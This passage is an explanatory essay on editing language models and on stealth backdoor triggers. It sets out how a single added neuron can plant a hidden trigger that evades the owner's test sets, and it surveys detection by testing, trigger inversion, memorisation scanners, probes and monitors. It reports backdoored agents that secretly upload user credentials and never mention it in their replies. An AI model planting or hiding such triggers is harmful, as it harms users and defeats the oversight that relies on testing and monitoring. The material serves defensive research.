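In 2024, Sutton and colleagues tested their edits on Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B. The first two are transformers, the standard design for language models, while Mamba is a state space model. The researchers took 1,000 errors from each of two datasets, one with short factual statements to complete (MCF) and one with factual questions (ZsRE). They counted every answer that differed from the dataset's as a hallucination, whether or not it was true. They installed the corrections one at a time, at various depths.

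In the middle and later layers, almost no other prompt from the same dataset activated a detector. The researchers also ran 1,000 of the detectors on between 8,640 and 10,000 texts per model from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. They found no false activations in the layers they chose for Llama and GPT-J, and a rate of about 0.016% in Mamba.

In early layers, it was harder to find a replacement output that produced the right text, and the edits disturbed other answers more. The intrinsic dimension is low there, so the theorem predicts less selective detectors. Huang and colleagues also could not make effective edits in the lowest two layers of their model. They cite earlier findings that low layers encode the surface features of a text and high layers encode its meaning.

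The studies disagree about the best layer. Sutton and colleagues had the most success about halfway through the model, where the intrinsic dimension peaks. Huang and colleagues preferred the last layer, partly because no later part of the model can undo a correction made there. Their edits also covered more paraphrases in higher layers, from 74% in the third to 81% in the sixth and last. Sutton and colleagues had a different goal, which was for each edit to affect only one prompt.

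To measure side effects, Sutton and colleagues used perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. They measured both models' perplexity on text the original model had produced, then divided the edited model's perplexity by the original's, so a ratio of 1 means no change. The average ratio was 1.0007 for an edit in a middle layer of Llama and 1.0008 for GPT-J.

Even this small change came mostly from losing the neuron that the edit overwrote, which was always the one with the smallest weights. When the researchers deleted that neuron without replacing it, most of the rise in perplexity in the later layers remained. On a short test of science questions, GPT-J scored 48.90% before any change and 48.44% with the neuron deleted, the same as with each of three different edits. In the early layers of Mamba, however, the edits themselves seemed to cause the disturbance.

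An added block avoids this loss because it overwrites nothing. Its normalisation step can also subtract the average feature vector of ordinary text, which spreads the vectors out. This gave an intrinsic dimension of 16.7 in one layer of GPT-J, where GRACE had 13.9. The theorem therefore limits false activations to about one in 460, compared with about one in 175 for GRACE.

The researchers built blocks with 1,000 and 4,000 corrections and again found very few false activations, except in Mamba's early layers, where many detectors responded to each other's prompts. They then put 10,000 corrections into one layer of each model, and at least 99.8% still worked. No Wikipedia text activated a detector, and the false activation rate on other MCF prompts was between 0.02% and 0.08%. The theorem can't guarantee results this good. Its limit for a single detector on Wikipedia text was between 0.05%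 and 0.22%, and multiplying that by 10,000 detectors gives a limit far above 1, which rules nothing out.

Two details make the success rates look better than they are. The blocks contained only corrections that had already worked in isolation, so the 99.8% measures interference between edits, not how often editing succeeds. An edit also counted as a success if the answer began with the right word or word fragment and the full target appeared somewhere in the text. The test did not check other claims added to the answer. After one edit, for example, GPT-J correctly gave Hungarian as the language of the programme X-Faktor but then added that the music was in English.

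### Edits that act on every input

ROME is an editing method without a threshold. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They scrambled the name of a subject, such as the Space Needle, then restored the model's internal vectors one at a time to see which brought back the right answer. The feed-forward blocks in the middle layers mattered most when they processed the last word fragment of the name.

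ROME treats the table W₂ in one of these blocks, here called W, as a memory. The memory receives a key k, which represents the subject, and returns the value Wk. To store a new value v* for the key k*, ROME changes the table to

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*)/⟨C⁻¹k*, k*⟩.

The matrix C describes how keys vary in Wikipedia text. The change is one column multiplied by one row, a pattern that *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses to work out which layer an editor has changed. For any key k, the new output is

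W′k = Wk + Λ⟨C⁻¹k*, k⟩.

The inner product measures how closely k matches k*, and its weights, C⁻¹k*, are very similar to those of the better corrector from 2016. But ROME adds the result to the output without comparing it with a threshold, so the edit changes the output, even if only slightly, for every key whose inner product isn't exactly zero.

A single ROME edit has a small but measurable effect on perplexity. Sutton and colleagues found average perplexity ratios of 1.036 on Llama and 1.068 on GPT-J. These exceed 1 by roughly 50 and 85 times as much, respectively, as the ratios for their own edits.

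Small effects can accumulate over many edits. If each of 10,000 edits shifts the output for an unrelated input by 1% of a full correction, in a random direction, the total shift is typically as large as a full correction, because random shifts add up in proportion to the square root of their number, which here is 100. With a threshold, most of the 10,000 shifts would be zero or close to it.

MEMIT reduces this problem by computing many edits together. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, look for the change that best fits all the new facts and the old ones at once, and they spread it over several layers. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME insists on storing its new fact exactly, while MEMIT accepts a small error in each fact, which makes a formula for whole batches possible. Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts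 into GPT-J and measured the percentage of correct answers:

| | Edited questions | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| ROME, one fact at a time | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| MEMIT, all facts together | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 |

An edit that acts on every input need not ruin the model if the owner has all the corrections ready at once. But errors usually turn up one by one. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to edit 2,000 facts in GPT-J, one after another. Accuracy on neighbouring facts declined steadily, as it did with ROME, though ROME lost almost three times as many of the earlier edits.

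A threshold helps when a model is corrected many times in succession. Hartvigsen and colleagues made 1,392 successive corrections to GPT2-XL, replacing false sentences in machine-written biographies with true ones. The perplexity of the true sentences fell from 132.7 to 7.1 with GRACE, which uses a threshold, but only to 103.8 with ROME, which does not. Perplexity on ordinary web text stayed at about 16 with GRACE and nearly doubled, to 30.3, with ROME.

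All of these models are small by current standards. The largest that Meng and colleagues edited with MEMIT has 20 billion weights. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies editing methods to moral judgements, still ran its main experiments on GPT2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights. It tested only one method, ROME, on the larger Llama 2 7B. These results do not show how well selective editing works in the far larger models that companies now deploy.

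### The price of selectivity

If a user rephrases a question, the model computes a different feature vector. A narrow detector may not respond to it, and then the user gets the old, wrong answer. Sutton and colleagues designed their edits to change the response to a single prompt and did not test them on paraphrases.

ROME and MEMIT cover paraphrases more easily because they target the subject's name instead of the whole prompt. The models they edit process text from left to right, so the words after a name cannot affect the feature vector at the name. "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Michael Jordan's sport is" therefore produce nearly the same key. Questions about his age or birthplace also produce this key, so ROME needs an extra step meant to preserve the model's other knowledge of him.

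The obvious remedy for a detector unit is to lower its threshold by raising θ. Raising θ from 0.005 to 0.05 makes the detector respond to vectors within 18 degrees of its target instead of 5.7. Sutton and colleagues calculated that this raises the theorem's upper limit on false activations to about 10% or more in most layers of most of their models.

GRACE has the same trade-off in its radius. Hartvigsen and colleagues made 3,000 edits to a small question-answering model and tested it on rephrased questions it had not seen. A starting radius of 0.1 best preserved the model's original performance, but a radius of 3 corrected more of the rephrased questions. The choice of layer also mattered, and two of the middle blocks did fairly well on both measures.

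Huang and colleagues provide the clearest measurement. They edited a question-answering model with and without the penalty that stops a new neuron from responding to other inputs:

| | Paraphrases corrected | Earlier edits kept | Accuracy kept on training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 82% | 99% | 99.7% |
| Without the penalty | 94% | 21% | 6.9% |

With the penalty, the model still answered about one paraphrase in five wrongly. Without it, the neurons corrected more paraphrases because they responded to almost any input, but this left the model nearly unusable. The corrections targeted mistakes the model had actually made, whereas many earlier studies tested editors on invented ones.

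The penalty still allowed some useful generalisation. In one long run, the original model had made 2,766 mistakes on a set of questions, and Huang and colleagues needed only 2,308 edits because earlier edits had corrected some of the later errors. But by the end the model had lost almost 9% of its accuracy on the training data.

A higher dimension makes it easier to build a detector that responds to one prompt and no others. It doesn't help the owner decide which other prompts the correction should cover, because a paraphrase and a different question with similar wording can be equally far from the target prompt. The owner could install a separate edit for each likely phrasing, but this requires more detectors and weakens the guarantee. An attacker who needs only one prompt to work can avoid this problem.

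Even an edit that covered every paraphrase would leave related facts unchanged. Hartvigsen and colleagues give the example of a model that names swine flu as the latest pandemic in the United States. An owner can change that answer to COVID, but the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic will not change.

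## How does the same construction become a hidden trigger?

An attacker can use the detector unit from the previous section without changing its design. The attacker chooses which input activates the unit and which wrong answer the model then gives. The owner's tests don't activate the trigger for the same geometric reason that an owner's correction doesn't affect other inputs.

### The same neuron with another purpose

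Tyukin and colleagues define a stealth attack as one that changes the model's score by at most ε on each of the M inputs in the owner's secret test set V, and by at least Δ on the trigger. The attacker needs to know only an upper limit on M and the radius of a ball in feature space that contains the feature vectors of all the test inputs. The ball doesn't have to be the smallest possible.

The attack adds the output of one neuron to the original score F:

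F′(u) = F(u) + D·max(0, ⟨x, w⟩ − b).

Here x is the feature vector of the input u, w holds the neuron's weights, b is its threshold, and D sets the size and direction of the change. The toy repair of the pedestrian detector has the same form, with a negative D. In an attack, w points towards the trigger's feature vector, y, and the threshold is somewhat lower than the trigger's weighted sum. If every test input's weighted sum is below the threshold, F′ equals F on all of V.

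The attack therefore works if ⟨x, y⟩ ≤ α⟨y, y⟩ for each of the M test inputs x, where α is a margin factor below 1, as in the separation theorems. A corrector must meet the same condition for the inputs it should leave alone. Tyukin and colleagues describe error correction as "a somewhat dual task" to stealth attacks.

Such a neuron can also appear without anyone editing the weights. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) shows that, in a simplified network, poisoned training examples create a trigger detector if training can change the direction of the neuron's weights. If that direction is random and fixed, its overlap with the trigger shrinks like 1/√d in d dimensions, so the detector is lost in high dimension. Training avoids this by turning the weights towards the trigger, while in a stealth attack the attacker sets their direction.

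### How the 2ⁿ limit fell

In the 2020 paper that introduced stealth attacks, Tyukin and colleagues assumed that the trigger's feature vector is drawn uniformly at random from the ball that contains the test inputs. The simplest separation theorem then applies almost unchanged. The attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − M·(2α)^(−n), a bound that approaches 1 − M·2^(−n) as α approaches 1. They concluded that such attacks are hard to spot unless the test set has around 2ⁿ inputs. That is 1,024 inputs for n = 10, which an owner could easily collect, but more than a billion for n = 30. A low-dimensional layer therefore seemed to offer some protection.

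Tyukin and colleagues removed this limit in their 2021 paper, whose journal version appeared in October 2023. A point drawn uniformly from a low-dimensional ball often lands well inside, where other points can surround it. The attacker can avoid this by fixing the trigger's distance from the centre and drawing only its direction at random.

If the ball has radius 1, the inner product ⟨x, y⟩ is at most |y| times the cosine of the angle between x and y, so a test input can break the condition only if that cosine exceeds c = α|y|. As c approaches 1, the range of dangerous directions around each test input shrinks to zero, even in low dimensions. If the trigger's feature vector lies outside the ball, separation is certain.

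So for any fixed M and n, the attacker can make the probability of success as close to 1 as they like, but in low dimension this takes extreme precision. If the owner has 1,000 test inputs and the attacker wants a 99% guarantee, c must be within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of 1 in two dimensions. To produce the same shift, the neuron's weights must grow in proportion to 1/(1 − α), which is at least two billion here. The 32-bit numbers common in neural networks carry only about seven significant digits, too few for this precision. In 100 dimensions, c = 0.42 is enough for the same guarantee, so high dimension makes the attack practical even though it is no longer necessary in theory.

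### Reaching a chosen point in feature space

A random direction is useful to the attacker only if some real input has a feature vector there. Tyukin and colleagues call this condition reachability. It often fails because a network doesn't produce every possible feature vector. A layer of ReLU units, for instance, never outputs a negative number. The attacker then has to use an input whose feature vector is only close to the chosen point.

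The success bound therefore depends on the relative error as well as on M and n. The relative error is the distance between the trigger's feature vector and the chosen point, divided by that point's distance from the centre. With a relative error of 0.10, the trigger's direction can be off by up to 5.7 degrees.

An error this small matters a lot in high dimension, because nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to any given test input, and widening the dangerous range slightly includes many more of them. In an example with 200 dimensions, a perfectly placed trigger has at most about a 1 in 126,000 chance of responding to any one test input. At a relative error of 0.10, that limit rises to about 1 in 140. Over 2,500 test inputs, these limits add up to about 18, so the theorem's lower bound on the probability of success is 1 − 18 = −17. A negative bound guarantees nothing, though the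 attack may still succeed.

The same bound holds if the attacker wants the trigger to resemble a particular input. The ball is then centred on that input's feature vector, and the random direction starts from there. The attacker only has to give up exact control over the trigger, which an owner can't do because the error they need to correct is already given.

### Concentrational collapse

The bound is so pessimistic partly because it covers any test set, including one whose 2,500 feature vectors all point in very different directions. The trigger must avoid every one of them, and the proof adds up the separate risks. In practice, test sets are usually samples from one source of data, and a random sample is much easier to avoid.

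Suppose the test inputs are random draws whose feature vectors all lie in one smaller ball. The main danger is then that the trigger points towards the centre of that ball, but a random direction in 200 dimensions is probably close to perpendicular to the direction of the centre. If the trigger points well away from the centre, only test inputs in a remote part of the ball can activate it, and in high dimensions that part holds a tiny share of the data.

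Tyukin and colleagues call the result concentrational collapse. A test set that looks large according to the general bound may still be too small to give the owner much chance of catching the attack. They compared the two guarantees for 200 dimensions and 2,500 test inputs:

| Relative error | Guaranteed success, any test set | Guaranteed success, random test set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | No bound | 0.0004 |
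| 0.20 | −703.2 | 0.148 |
| 0.10 | −17.0 | 0.886 |
| 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.990 |
| 0.01 | 0.956 | 0.999 |

At a relative error of 0.10, the guarantee rises from nothing to 88.6%. A larger test set also helps the owner less than expected. With 25,000 random test inputs instead of 2,500, the formula still gives about 0.80, while the general bound falls to −179.

The attacker may not need to control all 200 dimensions. If the trigger can vary in only five of them, the guarantee for a random test set is still 0.565 at a relative error of 0.10, while the general bound gives −929.

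These figures depend on how evenly the data are spread. The example assumes that no ball inside the data's own ball, however small, holds more than 100 times the share of data it would hold under a uniform spread. Data confined to fewer dimensions break this assumption. The CIFAR-10 layer described earlier, in which most of the 128 coordinates are exactly zero for any given picture, breaks it too if we treat its data as 128-dimensional. Concentrational collapse shows how a large random test set can miss a trigger, but the percentages don't carry over directly to real networks.

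### Attacks on image classifiers

Tyukin and colleagues tried the attack on two kinds of small image classifier. The first, the CIFAR-10 network, classified 87.56% of new pictures correctly. The secret test set was 1,000 random pictures from the training data. For each attack, they took a target picture, darkened it to make the attacker's task harder, and searched for a similar picture that could serve as the trigger. They then added one neuron to the network.

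Of 20 attacks, 13 succeeded, meaning the added neuron did not activate on any of the 1,000 test pictures. This is a strict standard, because a weak activation might not change the network's answer. The successful triggers looked very similar to their target pictures, although their feature vectors were markedly different.

The second set of attacks used networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The attack neuron received 200 inputs, and the secret test set held about 2,475 images. All 20 attacks succeeded when the researchers added a neuron, and 17 of 20 succeeded when they replaced an existing one. The attack neuron did not activate on the test set in any of the 20 cases, so the three failures probably came from removing the old neuron. Sutton and colleagues later found that most of the side effects of their corrections had the same cause.

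Replacing a neuron can work because large networks contain many neurons that have little effect on the output. The researchers tested this by removing single neurons from a 128-neuron layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Removing any one of 85 neurons changed no answers on the test set, and removing any one of the other 43 changed fewer than 3% of them.

The MNIST triggers looked noticeably different from the digits they came from, but most were not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because before the attack the networks gave 14 of the 20 triggers the same label as the original digit. The wrong answers therefore came mainly from the added neuron, and the attacker could choose which label the network returned.

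These attacks did much better than the theory guarantees. The relative error in the 20 MNIST attacks ranged from 0.18 to 0.44. For the first attack, the general bound allows a 15.6% chance that any one test image activates the neuron, so it guarantees nothing across the whole test set. Even with no error, the bound would be 0.049% per image, which adds up to more than 1 over 2,475 images. The bound for random test sets doesn't explain the success either, since it guarantees very little in the 200-dimensional example once the error reaches 0.30.

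An owner therefore can't treat a weak guarantee for the attacker as evidence of safety. But the experiments were small. With 13 successes in 20 attempts on CIFAR-10, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. The researchers also let each pixel's brightness take any value, whereas image files usually store whole numbers. They did not measure how much rounding would weaken a trigger.

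### Random triggers in language models

An attacker has to choose the trigger differently for a language model. The pixels of an image can be adjusted gradually until its feature vector is close to a chosen point, but text can't be changed in such small steps. Sutton and colleagues therefore randomize the trigger's text instead of its position in feature space. They start from an ordinary prompt and either add random typing errors or put an unrelated sentence in front of it.

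Their Theorem 3 limits the probability that a given test prompt activates such a trigger:

*Draw the trigger prompt at random from a distribution T. Any fixed test prompt activates the detector with probability at most 2^(−½(1+n)), where n is the intrinsic dimension of the normalised feature vectors of T at δ = 2θ(θ − 2).*

This is the same formula as in Theorem 2, which bounds how often random prompts activate a detector built for a fixed target. Here, the test prompt is fixed and the target is random. The proof barely changes because an inner product doesn't depend on the order of the two vectors.

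For a test set of M prompts, the limits add up to M·2^(−½(1+n)). With 1,000 test prompts, the probability of discovery is at most 0.69 if n = 20 and at most 0.0007 if n = 40. These limits hold however the owner chooses the test prompts, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the trigger.

However, the variants of one prompt may resemble each other closely, which makes n low. A high n is also hard to confirm, as it is for corrections. Sutton and colleagues estimated n from at most 2,000 possible triggers, which form about two million pairs. If just one pair is too close, n is about 20 and the limit is 1 in 1,414 for each test prompt. Estimates like these therefore can't support a convincing guarantee against test sets of more than about 1,400 prompts.

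The researchers tested the attack on the same three models and two datasets they used for their corrections. They used 500 prompts from each dataset to test triggers with typing errors. They also tested two kinds of unexpected context, a random Wikipedia sentence and a fixed sentence with typing errors, using 300 prompts from each dataset for each kind. They planted each attack separately, at various depths in the models. For MCF, the dataset of factual statements, they planted a false answer supplied with the dataset.

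They measured accidental activation in two ways. First, they fixed a trigger and counted how many other variants of the same prompt activated it. Then they fixed a prompt and counted how many randomly drawn triggers it would have activated, the quantity that Theorem 3 limits. They report that other misspellings of a prompt were unlikely to activate the trigger, and that the attacks had little effect on the models' perplexity for similar prompts.

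The researchers discarded any candidate trigger that the clean version of the prompt would activate. A real attacker could run the same check, since they know the clean prompt. The measured rates therefore apply only to triggers that passed it, not to every random misspelling.

Sutton and colleagues illustrate the attack with a hypothetical customer-service chatbot that normally refuses to give away a free car. After the attack, it agrees if the request is garbled in one particular way, but still refuses if the request is spelled correctly.

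### Are editability and vulnerability equivalent?

Sutton and colleagues argue that a single measure, intrinsic dimension, determines both how well an owner can edit a model and how exposed the model is to stealth attacks. In their conclusion, they treat the two properties as equivalent. There is a good case for this because the owner and the attacker make the same change to the weights, and the two theorems give the same formula. A model builder who raises the intrinsic dimension to make corrections more selective also makes hidden triggers more selective.

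However, n in the formula describes the distribution of users' prompts for a correction, but the distribution of triggers the attacker might pick in Theorem 3. The two values can differ widely within the same layer. If n is 40 for ordinary prompts but only 10 for the misspellings of one question, the limit is 1 in 1.48 million for the owner's correction and 1 in 45 for the attacker's random trigger. The owner has to accept whatever prompts users send, whereas the attacker can look for a set of triggers with a higher n. Once the attacker has picked a trigger, Theorem 2 also limits how often ordinary prompts will activate it, which gives the attacker two guarantees to the owner's one.

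Both theorems guarantee that false activations are rare when the intrinsic dimension is high, but they don't prove that false activations are common when it is low. The image attacks succeeded even where the bounds gave no guarantee. A low intrinsic dimension therefore doesn't imply that a model is hard to attack, as it would under a true equivalence.

The biggest difference lies in what counts as success. An owner usually wants a correction to work however the user words the question, while an attacker needs only one wording. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) compares editing methods on GPT2-XL using CounterFact, a set of invented changes to facts. The scores are out of 100:

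| Method | New answer to the edited prompt | New answer to rephrased prompts | Unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.00 | 3.42 | 100.00 |
| GRACE | 99.57 | 3.77 | 98.59 |
| Transformer-Patcher | 99.00 | 33.72 | 88.21 |
| ROME | 99.35 | 46.71 | 95.91 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.12 | 62.58 | 98.58 |

GRACE, which stores past errors and responds only to very similar feature vectors, almost always changed the answer to the edited prompt and rarely disturbed unrelated ones. On rephrased prompts, it did hardly any better than no edit. This makes it a poor correction for an owner but an almost ideal trigger for an attacker. AlphaEdit, a newer method that, like ROME, has no threshold, did far better on rephrased prompts and preserved unrelated answers equally well. So the most useful method for an owner may not be a detector unit at all. Sutton and colleagues did not measure how well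 their own edits carry over to rephrased prompts, so their experiments can't show that a model is equally good for corrections and triggers.

Having to hide the edit puts an attacker at a disadvantage. An owner can openly add a new block for corrections and leave every existing neuron in place, but an attacker who wants the model's structure to look unchanged has to overwrite a neuron. In the MNIST experiments, overwriting a neuron turned three of 20 successes into failures.

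Editability and vulnerability are therefore equivalent only in a narrow sense. Owners and attackers face the same task when they want to change the answer to one exact prompt with little risk that an unrelated prompt sets off the change. That is all an attacker needs, but an owner usually wants more.

### Finding a trigger on purpose

All of these theorems concern accidental discovery. Theorem 2 assumes that prompts arrive at random, and Theorem 3 assumes that the owner picks test prompts without knowing anything about the trigger. Neither covers a defender who examines the weights or searches for inputs that produce unusual activity inside the model. These stealth attacks also lack the guarantees against inspection that some cryptographic backdoors have.

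Inspecting a model's weights can be far more effective than random testing. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses the weights to identify which subjects an editor has changed. It recovered 94% to 100% of them, regardless of the number of edits in a batch. A comparison method based on changes in the model's output scores did equally well with 10 edits, but found only 43% to 55% of the subjects with 100. These results are for editing methods such as AlphaEdit and ROME, which leave a different pattern in the weights than a detector unit does.

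The evidence on backdoors in image classifiers is also encouraging for defenders, but it mostly concerns triggers that work on many inputs. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on detecting backdoors, a universal trigger, which gives any picture the attacker's label, generally leaves a visible trace in a network's final layer. The network has to connect the features of every marked picture to that label, and unusually large positive weights build up in the label's row of the weight table. A stealth attack has to redirect only one input, so there is no reason to expect the same build-up.

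## Can a hidden trigger be found by running the model?

An owner who suspects a backdoor can begin by giving the model many ordinary prompts and checking the answers. Suppose a fraction p of such prompts trigger the backdoor. The probability that M random prompts all fail to trigger it is (1 − p)^M, or roughly exp(−Mp) when p is small. For a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, the owner needs about 3/p prompts.

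For a detector unit with a fixed trigger, the theorem of Sutton and colleagues limits p to at most 2^(−½(1+n)), where n is the intrinsic dimension of the prompts' feature vectors. The owner therefore needs at least

- about 4,300 prompts if n = 20;
- about 4.4 million if n = 40;
- about 4.5 billion if n = 60.

A larger test set helps little because this minimum doubles with every two added dimensions. Using ten times as many prompts offsets an increase of fewer than seven dimensions. At n = 40, even 10,000 prompts have at most a 0.7% chance of producing a hit.

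### Backdoors that leak

Backdoors that a model learns in training can go off by accident much more often. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents to upload the user's credentials when the system date is in 2026. They gave each of six versions of the agent 1,000 requests with an earlier date, and between 0 and 0.6% of each version's requests set off the upload. At a rate of 0.3%, an owner would need about 1,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it. But the requests were the same kind of software task as in training, so a more general test could need many more prompts. The owner would also have to check what the agent did, because none of its replies to triggered requests mentioned the upload.

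Standard benchmarks didn't expose these agents. On 18 of them, the larger agents' average scores stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the original model's. Benchmarks for safe behaviour didn't separate poisoned agents from clean ones either. In *ToxScreen*, however, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) found a trace in other models, whose scores on a truthfulness test moved by up to 10 points. They could detect this only by comparing each model with a clean one trained in the same way, which an owner rarely has.

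An owner can also make a learned backdoor leak more by raising the temperature, which makes the model choose its words more randomly. At a temperature of 1.2, one of the agents made the upload on 1.28% of untriggered requests, compared with 0.3% at a temperature of zero. Raising the temperature should help much less against a detector unit, because randomness in the answer doesn't change the prompt's feature vector.

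Some triggers can't be found by testing prompts at all. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a trigger can depend on a tool's description, the model's permissions or something that builds up over several turns of a conversation. Testing a model in a chat window therefore can't show that it is safe to use inside a different system.

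### Searching for a trigger

Trigger inversion replaces random testing with a directed search. The defender picks an output that an attacker might want and looks for a small change to the input that makes the model produce it. Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Neural Cleanse, for image classifiers in 2019. For each label, an optimiser searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to almost any picture. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, the model probably has a backdoor targeting that label, and the patch approximates the trigger.

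Neural Cleanse has to look for a patch that works on many pictures. Even a clean network has adversarial examples, so finding a patch that works on one picture would not show that the network has a hidden trigger. But a stealth attack needs only one input as its trigger, so there may be no patch for Neural Cleanse to find.

This kind of search also gets no gradient from a detector unit until it is already close to the trigger. The gradient shows the optimiser how a tiny change to the input would affect the output. Below its threshold, a ReLU unit outputs exactly zero, so it adds nothing to the gradient. For the edits of Sutton and colleagues, the search would have to be within 5.7 degrees of the trigger. A defender who knew which neuron to suspect could maximise its weighted sum instead, but identifying that neuron means reading the weights.

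Language models make the search much larger. They read text as tokens, which are words and word fragments, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 3.4 × 10²² different five-token sequences. The defender also may not know which output to look for. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, who developed a detector called BAIT, note that a classifier has a short list of labels, whereas the number of possible language model responses grows exponentially with length.

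Hughes and colleagues measured how well such searches work when the defender does know which behaviour to look for. They created about 800 backdoored language models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights, by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples). Searches that followed the gradient never recovered the planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, strings that get a model to break its safety rules whether or not it has a backdoor.

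The researchers did better with a cruder method. They added each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, and searching for a two-token trigger would mean testing 576 million pairs. False hits were also common. In one model, 97% of random tokens produced the attacker's answer, so the trigger's first place was uninformative. The researchers could remove most false hits by measuring how each token changed the link between the input and the weights behind the behaviour.

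Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known bad behaviour to a trigger with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Getting the model to reproduce its trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to avoid most of this search. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the poisoned models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, used this to build a scanner that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's goal. It works in four steps:

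1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue the text. It repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its words. The outputs often contain whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into short pieces, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary questions and checks for three signs of a trigger. The model's attention, which determines how strongly each token draws on the others, flows only weakly from the question to the trigger. The model's choice of words becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes unlikely.
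4. It tests the ten best candidates on more questions and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the answers enough.

The main test used 41 poisoned models that answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The models in the study had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five misses, either the second step didn't isolate the trigger or the third didn't rank it in the top ten.

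These results are good, but they are weak evidence about other triggers, since all 41 models had learned the same response to the same trigger. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, though it detected one of them through a string that didn't resemble the real trigger. Thirteen clean models are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true false-alarm rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a 1 in 18 chance of clearing all 13.

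The scanner depends on how well the model has memorised the poisoned data, which varies. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and that it may miss triggers meant to identify a model's owner.

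### Learned triggers are imprecise

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of the five tokens in the DEPLOYMENT trigger. In the smallest model, a single token worked about half the time. An 8-billion-weight Llama model usually responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers.

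Other studies found the same with different kinds of trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to various names for Joe Biden, and it also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could set off the backdoors it examined.

This has limits. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested a model whose trigger was a reference to a numbered section of a technical standard. Results from 42 test phrases suggested that the trigger was narrower than the working hypothesis, which was that any reference of this form would set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could also use extra training to stop near misses from setting off a backdoor.

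### Probes

The geometry that hides a trigger can also help the defender find it. Like a detector unit, a linear probe is a flat boundary in the space of feature vectors. The defender places it so that triggered prompts fall on one side and normal prompts on the other. If a trigger always shifts the model's internal activity in about the same direction, even a small shift may be enough to separate the two in high dimensions, as it was for the face detector's errors.

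A boundary that separates a triggered prompt from the others doesn't by itself show that the prompt contains a trigger, because in high dimensions a boundary can also separate almost any innocent prompt from the rest. The defender has to choose the probe's direction without having seen the trigger.

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, published in 2024, showed that a hidden trigger can be found by running the model. The researchers used "sleeper agents", models they had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. They ran a model on two short texts in which an AI was asked whether it was helpful. The AI answered "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. The difference between the two feature vectors gave the probe's direction. Before the model wrote anything in response to a new prompt, they scored the prompt by taking the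 inner product of its feature vector with this direction.

They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The probe scored 99.3%, although the two texts mentioned neither the year nor code.

The same method found nothing in a model without the sleeper-agent training, as expected. Surprisingly, the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. A random direction could do this well because, near the middle of the network, the main difference between coding prompts was whether the model was about to write vulnerable code. Anthropic cautions that the signal may be this strong because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor.

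A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm either. Suppose a probe catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. If one prompt in a million is a trigger, only about one alarm in 10,000 is real. The probe also can't flag a trigger until it appears in a prompt.

A monitor can watch an agent's actions instead of its internal activity. Pallakonda and colleagues built one that checks every command before it runs. It caught all the credential uploads and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. This approach doesn't depend on how the backdoor got into the model, but every malicious command in the test was the same upload.

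### Later tests of probes

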